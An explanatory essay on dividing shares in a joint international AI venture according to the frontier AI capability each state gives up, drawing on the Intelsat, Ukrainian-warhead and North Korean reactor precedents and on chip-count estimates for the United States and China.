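# Allocating shares in an international AI venture by the frontier AI capability each state gives up

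## What it means to pay states in shares for giving up frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the means of building them: advanced chips, the data centres that hold them, and the people who know how to train large models. Few countries have much of it. According to Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the frontier AI states at the start of 2025 were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach the frontier.

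Several researchers have proposed that states stop building frontier AI systems separately and develop them through a single international venture that they own together. The states would then need an allocation key, which is a rule that sets each state's share of ownership based on facts about it. These might be its wealth, its population or the money it paid in. Under the renunciation key, each state's share is proportional to the frontier AI capability it gives up by joining. A state that closes a large programme would therefore own a lot of the venture, while a state with nothing to close would own nothing. Many people will find this unjust, but the reasoning behind the rule is fairly simple.

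### Why states might pool, and why some would want paying

The usual argument for pooling AI development is that it would reduce racing. Companies in rival countries treat each other as competitors, so each has a reason to keep going even when it would prefer to slow down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents a unified project as a way to move effort from development to safety research, while member states keep the power to restrict the project as they see fit. The paper also warns that the project would need coordination between states that may be unprecedented, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of its members.

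Cost is another reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for a project limited to the United States and its allies, estimates that chips, specialised data centres and energy would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. The balance of power is also a reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a shared project as one way to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the rest, provided that somebody can verify that no frontier development continues outside the project.

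Compensation matters because states that join must give up frontier AI, and some lose far more by doing so than others. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all states may gain from common rules but each has a reason to stay out if it thinks joining will hurt its own AI industry. They suggest making AI's benefits conditional on taking part, which makes "losing" the race seem less harmful.

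The payment might have to vary with the size of the programme a state gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that carrying on will cost it 10. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If the venture is worth 120, the state gains by joining only when its share exceeds a quarter. A state with a 5% chance of winning and costs of 5 expects nothing from the race, so it gains from any share. The share needed to bring a state in therefore rises with the strength of its programme, and the renunciation key uses measured capability as a rough stand-in for that strength. The chance of winning may not rise linearly with capability, and a government that fears an accident, or a war over AI, may accept a smaller share.

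### Why shares, and what a share carries

States could also pay each other in other ways. Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three categories: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds, which include equity in AI companies. They cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so leads the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A claim on profits does not have this effect, at least not directly.

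Equity also has an advantage over a lump sum because the parties need only agree on proportions. To set a cash price, they would have to agree today on what frontier AI will eventually be worth, and estimates of that differ enormously. Shares give states a stake in the venture's success, and the venture can release them in stages as states continue to comply. But shares are worth nothing if the venture fails, and a state that joined for the dividends has a motive to vote against a costly safety pause.

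A share is a fraction of the venture's equity and may carry profit rights, votes or both, so a state that holds shares may not have a vote. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a proposal for a corporation in which people and governments around the world could invest, describes three classes of stock. All three pay out profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Somebody with a thousand Class A shares would have the same number of votes as the holder of one Class C share and, if each share pays the same dividend, a thousand times the income. The proposal suggests that Class B and C shares might go only to citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework. Accepting it would then give a country's citizens access to shares with more votes, but that access would be the same for every country that accepted.

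The separation has a precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recounts that members earned returns on the capital they invested, while their votes depended on how much they used the system. The founders estimated usage from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but under the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, it could not hold more than 40% whatever its usage. This is a useful warning for any allocation formula, because a small choice about what to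 count moved votes between countries, and the members later overrode the formula.

### The renunciation key as a formula

Call the amount of capability that state *i* gives up *r_i*. This is its renounced capability: the difference between its baseline (the level from which the parties start counting) and what the agreement lets it keep. The key is then

share_i = r_i / (sum of all r)

Suppose three states measure capability by computing power alone, counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The agreement lets every state keep 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips for ordinary uses.

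| State | Baseline | Keeps | Gives up (r) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| B | 400,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| C | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

Counting only what each state gives up shifts ownership towards the biggest holder, because the same allowance is half of what C has and only a seventh of what A has. If the parties divided the venture by total holdings instead, A would get about 54%, B 31% and C 15%. A fourth state with 80,000 H100-equivalents would be under the allowance, so it would give up nothing and receive no shares.

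Each state's share also depends on how much the others surrender. If B doubled its surrender to 600,000 by building more before the count, A's share would fall from 60% to about 46% without A having changed anything. Every state therefore has a reason to build more capability so that it receives more shares for surrendering it, which is the rule's most obvious weakness. More refined formulas can weight several kinds of capability or cap the largest shares.

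### The nearest existing proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) probably contains the most detailed published division of equity in such a venture. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The note models its project on Intelsat. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so it is better read as a worked example than as a negotiating position.

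The United States gets 52% of the equity. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%, an average of a little under 2% each. Another 23% is for sale in stages to later members, including companies, and China may join on these terms. The remaining 10% goes to countries "in good standing", with half split equally per country and half by population.

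Founders invest in proportion to their equity and later members buy theirs, so members pay for 90% of the venture with money. The American majority also has a political rationale, which the note describes as a concession to feasibility given how dominant the United States already is in AI. Allocating shares by the capability each state gives up might well give the United States the largest share too, but its share and China's would both come from the same measurement.

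The 10% pool comes closest to paying states for giving up frontier AI. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) without the project's permission, and must not have attacked member countries. The pool therefore pays countries for abstaining, regardless of how much each gives up.

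With 190 eligible countries, the 5% that is split equally gives each one about 0.026% of the venture. If those countries hold nearly all of the world's people, a country with 1% of world population gets another 0.05% from the 5% that is split by population. Its total is about 0.076%, whether it shut down a frontier programme or never had one. China and India each have somewhat over 17% of the world's people, so each would get roughly 0.9%, although China has by far the larger frontier effort to stop. For a country that could never have afforded a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the shares are closer to a gift, though perhaps a sensible one, since they give that country a reason to support the arrangement. For China, they are very little compensation for giving up its programme. It could buy more from the 23%, but then it would be paying to join as well as giving up the programme.

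It is also unclear whether the pool's equity comes with votes or only a share of the profits. The note says that voting power depends on equity and that only countries may vote, which suggests that countries in good standing would have some say. But its draft treaty promises non-members a fraction of the profits and lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

### Money, or power as well

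That ambiguity relates to a distinction in the literature on strategic benefit-sharing, the use of AI's gains as a bargaining tool between states. Benefit-sharing, such as aid, dividends or monitored access to a model, leaves the relative power of giver and receiver roughly unchanged. Power-sharing changes it, for instance by giving the receiver a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) or a veto over deployment. The line between the two is blurry, because very large profits that nobody can revoke start to look like power.

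The claim is that benefits may be enough to win a modest concession, but that a state asked to sacrifice its own advanced programme may have to receive power. In a venture that the United States dominates, for example, China would stop its programme now and collect dividends later, from a partner that by then might have technology strong enough to ignore its promises with little consequence. If China expects that, offering a larger dividend does not help, because China doubts that anybody will pay it. Votes alone do not fully remove the doubt either, since a state that controls the data centres can ignore a vote. This is presumably why the Forethought note adds physical safeguards: kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding country can use, and encrypted weights split into pieces and spread among the founders. Countries outside the founding group get neither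 safeguard.

Forethought's series on the subject nevertheless proposes sharing relatively little power. Its core idea is that other countries need meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, with the United States in charge day to day. This makes American consent more likely. It is harder to see why a state with a serious AI programme of its own would accept the arrangement, though the proposal does not really depend on such a state accepting.

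Applying the renunciation key to votes would not give states power in proportion to what they gave up, because power is not proportional to votes. The voting threshold can matter more than the key. In the three-state example, if votes follow shares and a simple majority decides, State A wins every vote with its 60%, and B's 30% gives it no leverage. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs one partner, and C will do as well as B because A and C together hold 70%. C then has the same leverage as B after giving up a third as much.

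### What other proposals pay for

No published proposal appears to scale a state's compensation to the capability it gives up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found three incentives for signing: a joint research initiative, the distribution of AI resources and technologies, and trade restrictions against states that stay out. A state would get the benefits and avoid the restrictions by joining or complying, and the size of the programme it closed would not affect what it received.

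*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's plan for an international laboratory, promises revenue shares to AI companies that bring in skills, staff and intellectual property. These shares go to companies rather than states, and they reward contributions, which are different from giving up capability. A state could contribute a great deal to a venture and still run a rival programme at home, or it could close its programme and contribute nothing.

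The lack of an existing proposal is weak evidence against the idea. Most of this writing dates from 2023 or later, and much of it focuses on the United States and its allies, for whom investment is the natural basis for shares. How much to compensate states for giving up frontier AI becomes a pressing question only when the plan includes a rival with a large programme.

### Where US–China talks stand

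Governments are a long way from negotiating such an arrangement. In September 2026, the United States and China held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

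Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of the announced agreements commits either country to stop building anything or to own anything jointly.

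In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. If such restrictions work, China will have less computing power to give up, and would therefore receive a smaller share of the venture under a renunciation key.

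## Deciding what counts as giving capability up

In the three-state example, giving up capability meant holding fewer chips. A real agreement would also have to settle what happens to the chips, which activities stop, and which government gets credit for a data centre that a foreign company owns. These choices can change a state's share by tens of percentage points.

### Destroyed, switched off, capped or handed over

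Destroying chips is the easiest form of surrender to define, but also the most wasteful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, the 600,000 H100-equivalents that State A gives up would be worth nearly $19 billion, and most of them could do useful ordinary work. Destruction makes sense mainly if the parties doubt that they can monitor the chips.

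A state could instead switch its chips off and let inspectors seal them. This preserves the hardware, but it loses value as newer chips soon overtake it. Under a cap, the state gives up even less, since it goes on using its chips within agreed limits. But permitted and forbidden uses can run on the same machines, so somebody has to monitor what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose putting every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored site and, at first, giving inspectors continuous physical access.

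If a state hands its chips to the venture, the venture can use them, but the state may receive shares for them twice. Suppose the venture issues half its shares for contributions and half for renunciation. States X and Y each close a programme of 300,000 H100-equivalents. X hands over its chips and Y destroys its own. They split the renunciation half equally, but X also receives all of the contribution half, so it ends up with 75% of the venture even though both states gave up programmes of the same size.

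X deserves something extra, because the venture would otherwise have had to buy those chips. The simplest solution is for the venture to buy them from X for cash at market value, about $9.4 billion if they were new at the 2025 price, and issue no contribution shares for them. The renunciation shares then compensate X for promising not to replace the chips, since a state that sold its chips but was free to buy new ones would have given up nothing.

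### Training, deployment and research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt rather than a joint venture, but their proposal distinguishes between the activities a state might stop. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and let people keep using existing AI systems.

Suppose the three states adopt a limit on training and keep all their chips. Each then gives up the difference between the largest training run it could have done and the largest the agreement allows. A hundred thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of their rated speed can do roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. State A has seven times as many, so it could do about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

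| What the agreement says | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| No training run above 10^27 FLOP | 85% | 15% | 0% |

All three states could far exceed the lower threshold, so the shares under it follow total holdings. Under the higher threshold, which Forethought uses to define good standing, State C receives nothing because all its chips together could not reach the limit in three months. If the negotiators assume six-month runs instead, the last row becomes 67%, 29% and 4%, so they would probably spend a long time negotiating that assumption.

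A limit on training also leaves a gap, because better algorithms make models more capable without more computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and check compliance through means such as interviews and whistleblowers. It is hard to see how to award shares in proportion to the research a state gives up, since nobody knows what a closed laboratory would have discovered. The agreement could make stopping such research a condition of holding any shares, and calculate the shares from things that inspectors can count. That would disadvantage a state whose strength lies in its researchers.

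Deployment, or running finished models for users, is the activity states would be most reluctant to stop, because businesses and public services depend on it. There is still a case for including it, because chips that serve users can often train models too, and a state that stops training but keeps the best existing model also keeps its lead. If the agreement does not restrict deployment, the chips used for it should not count as surrendered hardware.

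### Whether the state can reverse the step

A state that has sealed its chips can unseal them and use them again fairly quickly, but if it has destroyed them, it must buy or make new ones. It therefore seems natural to give more shares for destroying chips than for sealing them. If a sealed chip counted half as much as a destroyed one, and two states each gave up 100,000 chips, the state that sealed them would get 33% of the shares and the state that destroyed them would get 67%.

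However, the right discount depends on the state as well as the act. Destroying chips may be a nearly permanent loss for a country that imports them under export controls, whereas a country with advanced chip factories can replace them. It would be better to weight each act by the time the state would need to rebuild, though inspectors could only estimate it.

Reversibility also protects the states that give up capability. A state that can restart its programme has some leverage over a venture that withholds dividends or ignores its votes. If a discount on reversible steps pushes the state into irreversible ones, it will want some other protection or a larger share from the start, when trust is lowest. It is probably better to credit reversible steps at the full rate but release the shares year by year while the programme stays shut.

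### The state that hosts the venture

In Forethought's plan, the United States would run the project day to day. If American companies moved their frontier work into it, the chips and engineers might stay in the same buildings. The United States would then have exchanged sole control of the world's largest programme for joint control of a bigger one on its own soil, yet formally it would have given its programme up. It could also seize the joint project if relations broke down.

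A host loses the power to decide alone what to train or whom to supply, and it shares the profits. Giving it no credit would be unfair, but full credit seems too generous. One possible rule would count the chips a host transfers only if other members could stop it from using them on its own, for instance through the shutdown switches that Forethought proposes.

The host's other data centres raise a simpler problem. Suppose State A hosts the venture and keeps running commercial AI services on 400,000 of the 600,000 H100-equivalents it was supposed to give up. It has then given up only 200,000, and the shares become 33% for A, 50% for B and 17% for C. A state with A's bargaining power would be unlikely to accept that, so it would press for a definition that counts compute as given up even if it still runs commercial services.

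When a state gives up capability also matters. The American-led project described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would start with a pilot, grow, and absorb the remaining projects only in its fourth phase, with agreements with adversaries following in the fifth. Until the fourth phase, members could run their own frontier programmes alongside the joint one, and a formula that allocates shares by capability given up should give them no credit for those programmes.

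### Companies, headquarters and sites

Private companies own most of the computing power that governments would give up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the key credits chips to the owner's home country, the United States gets credit for that entire share. If it credits them to the country where they are located, other countries where these companies have data centres get some of the credit.

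*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, shows how far the two rules can diverge. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 inputs and services and records which countries take part in each. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. These figures count kinds of activity, not volume, so they can't be used to calculate shares.

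Assigning credit by location has the advantage that a government can inspect a building on its territory and cut off the power. The argument for using headquarters is that the home government can order a company to stop everywhere, and may have more of the company's senior engineers in its jurisdiction. But as Liu and Turobov point out, neither link by itself establishes government control. A third rule would credit the state whose order would stop the work, and divide the credit if two states could each stop it. This rule is closer to what renunciation means, but it would produce more disputes.

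Under any of these rules, each chip should count once. If a host country and a home country both claim the same 200,000 chips, the total includes 200,000 chips that nobody gave up, and every other state's share shrinks. The state would receive the shares while the company's investors, many of them foreign, would lose the business, so the government would presumably have to compensate them. A government without the legal power to close a company's programme has nothing to renounce until it acquires that power.

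### Ukraine and the uranium in its warheads

Ukraine also had a dispute about ownership. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and 2,500 tactical ones were on Ukrainian territory. As Pifer (2011) recounts in *The Trilateral Process*, Ukraine's parliament insisted that the warheads belonged to Ukraine, which Russia denied. Both governments said launching the missiles required orders from both presidents. American officials tried to avoid the question of ownership, but they firmly believed that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium in the warheads.

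The parties based Ukraine's compensation on the highly enriched uranium in the strategic warheads. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations containing an equivalent amount of low-enriched uranium, less the cost of converting the uranium and making the fuel rods. Presidents Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin set the first instalment in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads, which is at most half a ton of uranium per warhead. Ukrainian representatives would monitor the dismantling of the warheads.

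The formula valued the warheads only as fuel, leaving out their power to deter an attack and the 176 missiles and 44 bombers that could carry them. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling and related work, which would help with Ukraine's costs but not compensate it for the value of the weapons. Ukraine also received security assurances that the other governments would respect its borders, but American officials took care that these were not legally binding.

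The formula also left out the tactical warheads. Ukraine had transferred these to Russia by May 1992, before any formula existed, but still wanted payment for them. Yeltsin promised compensation privately, by letter, because Russia feared that other former Soviet republics would make the same demand. The two sides later agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt. An AI venture could expect similar requests from states that had closed programmes before the agreement.

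Pifer describes Ukraine's nuclear arsenal, then the world's third largest, as a "wasting asset", which makes fuel a less meagre payment for it than it first appears. The warheads had a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would reach the end of it before 2000. A nuclear force of its own would also have cost Ukraine billions of dollars. Counting warheads alone would therefore have overstated what Ukraine was giving up, just as counting old chips at their original value would overstate what a state gives up in the AI venture.

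The exchange worked, and the last trains carrying warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline. But Russia broke its security assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine received the compensation that the parties had measured and delivered in stages, but lost the security that depended on Russia keeping its word.

### North Korea and its frozen reactors

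The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), a deal between the United States and North Korea that the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated to its members, committed North Korea to freezing its graphite-moderated reactors and eventually dismantling them. In return, an international consortium would supply light-water reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors are less useful for making weapons.

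North Korea had one working reactor of 5 megawatts and two under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The promised capacity was about eight times what North Korea would have had with all three reactors running, and 400 times what it had at the time. The consortium expected the cost to exceed $4 billion, which North Korea was supposed to repay without interest.

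Until the first new reactor was ready, the consortium would also deliver 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year to offset the energy that North Korea gave up. If power stations turned a third of the oil's heat into electricity, it would supply roughly 210 megawatts continuously. That is about what the three reactors together might have produced, and some forty times the output of the one that was working. The oil mostly compensated for latent capability, meaning capability that a state could build but has not built.

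North Korea probably wasn't giving up much electricity, since GAO reported that the reactors apparently had no connection to a power grid. The United States cared about the plutonium. The small reactor could make about 7 kilograms a year, and the two larger ones would have added 200, enough for about 50 bombs a year. Offering eight megawatts for each one given up was generous as an exchange of electricity, but it may have been a small concession for preventing that many bombs.

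The freeze covered the plutonium reactors and related facilities, but not every route to a bomb. Spent fuel containing about 25 kilograms of plutonium stayed in the country, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997) found that nobody had committed to pay for removing it or for dismantling the old reactors. According to Washington, North Korea admitted in October 2002 to a programme for enriching uranium, another way to make weapons material. The deal then collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that the consortium stopped the oil shipments in November, and that in December North Korea announced it would restart its frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors. The consortium ended the reactor project in May 2006 with 34.5% of the work done, according to NTI's *Geumho Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

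North Korea restarted the small reactor, but according to NTI it never finished the 50-megawatt or 200-megawatt reactors, despite periodic threats to resume work on the larger one. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement, North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. If the negotiators had refused to compensate North Korea for a reversible freeze, or for giving up reactors that did not yet exist, they would have excluded the two reactors that accounted for nearly all of the expected plutonium.

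## Measuring computing power and chip factories

North Korea's reactors were rated in megawatts, so negotiators could compare what they wanted closed with what they were offering. The nearest unit for AI is the H100-equivalent. It is convenient, but estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute in this unit range from 5% to 10%, and are higher if they include chips that Chinese companies rent.

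### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second and compares it with the same figure for Nvidia's H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. For chips that do not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 of Nvidia's A100 chips as 46,554 H100-equivalents, a little under a third each.

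Converting chips to H100-equivalents can greatly change each state's share. Suppose one state gives up 300,000 A100s and another gives up 100,000 H100s. By number of chips, the first state gets 75% of the shares. Its A100s equal about 95,000 H100s, so after conversion it gets 49%.

Peak speed ignores memory, however, so it can understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier export controls. It is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of fast memory, which helps it run trained models. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which count as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Buyers therefore paid over $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Chinese buyers could not legally buy H100s, which probably explains some of the difference. But they may also have got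 more use out of the H20 than its peak speed suggests, and a formula based on that speed would give them little credit for it.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An agreement that restricts deployment should probably use something like the newer index. Peak arithmetic speed is more reasonable for an agreement about training, though a chip's rated speed can overstate its performance. Epoch AI cautions that the ratings of Huawei's chips may not reflect how they perform in practice.

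A national total also doesn't show whether the chips are connected. Training a frontier model takes many chips working together, so a state with a million H100-equivalents in a hundred scattered sites would find it harder than a state with the same number on one campus. Sites vary widely in size. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

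### Estimating national totals

Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from sales. It works out how many chips the revenue reported by chip companies represents, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Chip Briefing newsletter's *Weekly* reports this share as roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Google alone had around 5 million.

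The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The ownership data cover five chip makers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The omission of other Chinese makers is becoming more serious, since Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon are also gaining ground in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

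Epoch AI does not use strict legal criteria to assign ownership, and it recommends against using its figures to work out a company's financial assets. Issuing equity based on those figures would be a similar use. Negotiators could use the figures to spot a declaration that looks much too high or too low, but they would need an actual count of chips to set the shares.

Customs records show where chips go, not who owns them. They can track most advanced AI chips because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to their users. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

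The same report gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If that is right, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, which is plausible given the export controls. But the report also wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so negotiators should check the 18% figure against the original data before using it.

China's percentage is about twice as high in the customs data as in the ownership data. The customs estimate includes more recent chips, and may include some that the ownership estimate misses, such as those from smaller Chinese makers or those smuggled through a third country. A chip that a foreign company owns and runs in China would also count towards China only in the customs data.

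Researchers can also add up the data centres they know about. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. This approach works less well for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing infrastructure is scarce.

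### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates chip smuggling in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents diverted from legitimate supply chains by the end of 2025. Half of that total comes from a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and most of the rest from allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that appears to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres contain. Epoch AI then discounts for chips that may never have reached China and, assuming that journalists and prosecutors detect about a quarter of what smugglers divert, scales the total up to about 530,000.

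The other method uses the number of dealers in China selling restricted chips and how many each one sells, and gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods produces a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the upper end would be more than half. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%.

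Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Estimates of chip smuggling often differ because they use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates a similar 466,000 chips, but converts this to 663,000 H100-equivalents because it thinks many of them were Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

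Two figures from December 2026, one in gigawatts and one in dollars, are harder to compare. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, values the chips at $10 billion, which would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Both fall within Epoch AI's range, but that range stops at the end of 2025, and smuggling presumably continued after that.

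### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely, according to a separate study of export controls by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This was legal when the study appeared in May. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips* reports that Tencent has a similar arrangement with Datasection, a Japanese company whose Nvidia chips are mostly in Japan and Australia. Japan, Australia and China could each claim to be giving up the chips in Australia, since a Japanese company owns them and a Chinese company uses them.

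Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that US-headquartered cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, and that Chinese customers could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of them after allowing for American AI companies' use. The upper figure is hard to believe, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest American developers together were using only about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. But even the lower figure is more than half of what Chinese companies own.

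*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August. The Commerce Department has since restricted them, so the true number may be falling. The restrictions also show that another government can take away rented compute by changing a rule. A state that gives up rented compute therefore gives up less than one that gives up chips it owns.

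### Matching the definition to the promise

The table below gives each country's percentage of the world total under different definitions. The rows that include smuggled or rented chips combine the estimates above and assume a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents.

| What counts | Date | United States | China | Form of renunciation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that the country's companies own | End of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | Just over 5% | Destroying chips or handing them over |
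| The same, plus smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 71% | About 8% (range 7–13%) | The same, if smuggled chips earn credit |
| Compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Sealing or capping data centres |
| Number of chips in the country | October 2026 | Not reported | About 18% | A limit on the number of chips |
| Compute that companies own, smuggle or rent | About the end of 2025 | 30–68% | 11–49% | A promise to stop training |

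If the United States and China were the only members and gave up everything in the table, China would get about 7% of the venture if shares were based on ownership, 12% if they were based on location, and between 14% and 62% if they were based on use. The range for use is far too wide to negotiate over.

Counting chips by owner suits an agreement to hand chips over, because a company can't hand over chips that belong to somebody else. Counting by location is better for sealing or capping, which depend on access to the building. If a state promises that its companies will stop training frontier models, the relevant quantity is the compute they can use, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Researchers know least about this quantity, but the parties could get better data by requiring cloud companies to report their foreign customers.

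The American share is also smaller when measured by use. The five developers were using 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 28% of the world's AI compute, while the five largest owners hold 71%. Much of the rest runs other work, such as advertising systems and services for cloud customers. If the agreement lets that work continue, the United States gives up closer to 28% than 71%. The share may be lower still, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users rather than to research and training. Epoch AI's figures on use cover only American developers, so the same calculation isn't yet possible for China.

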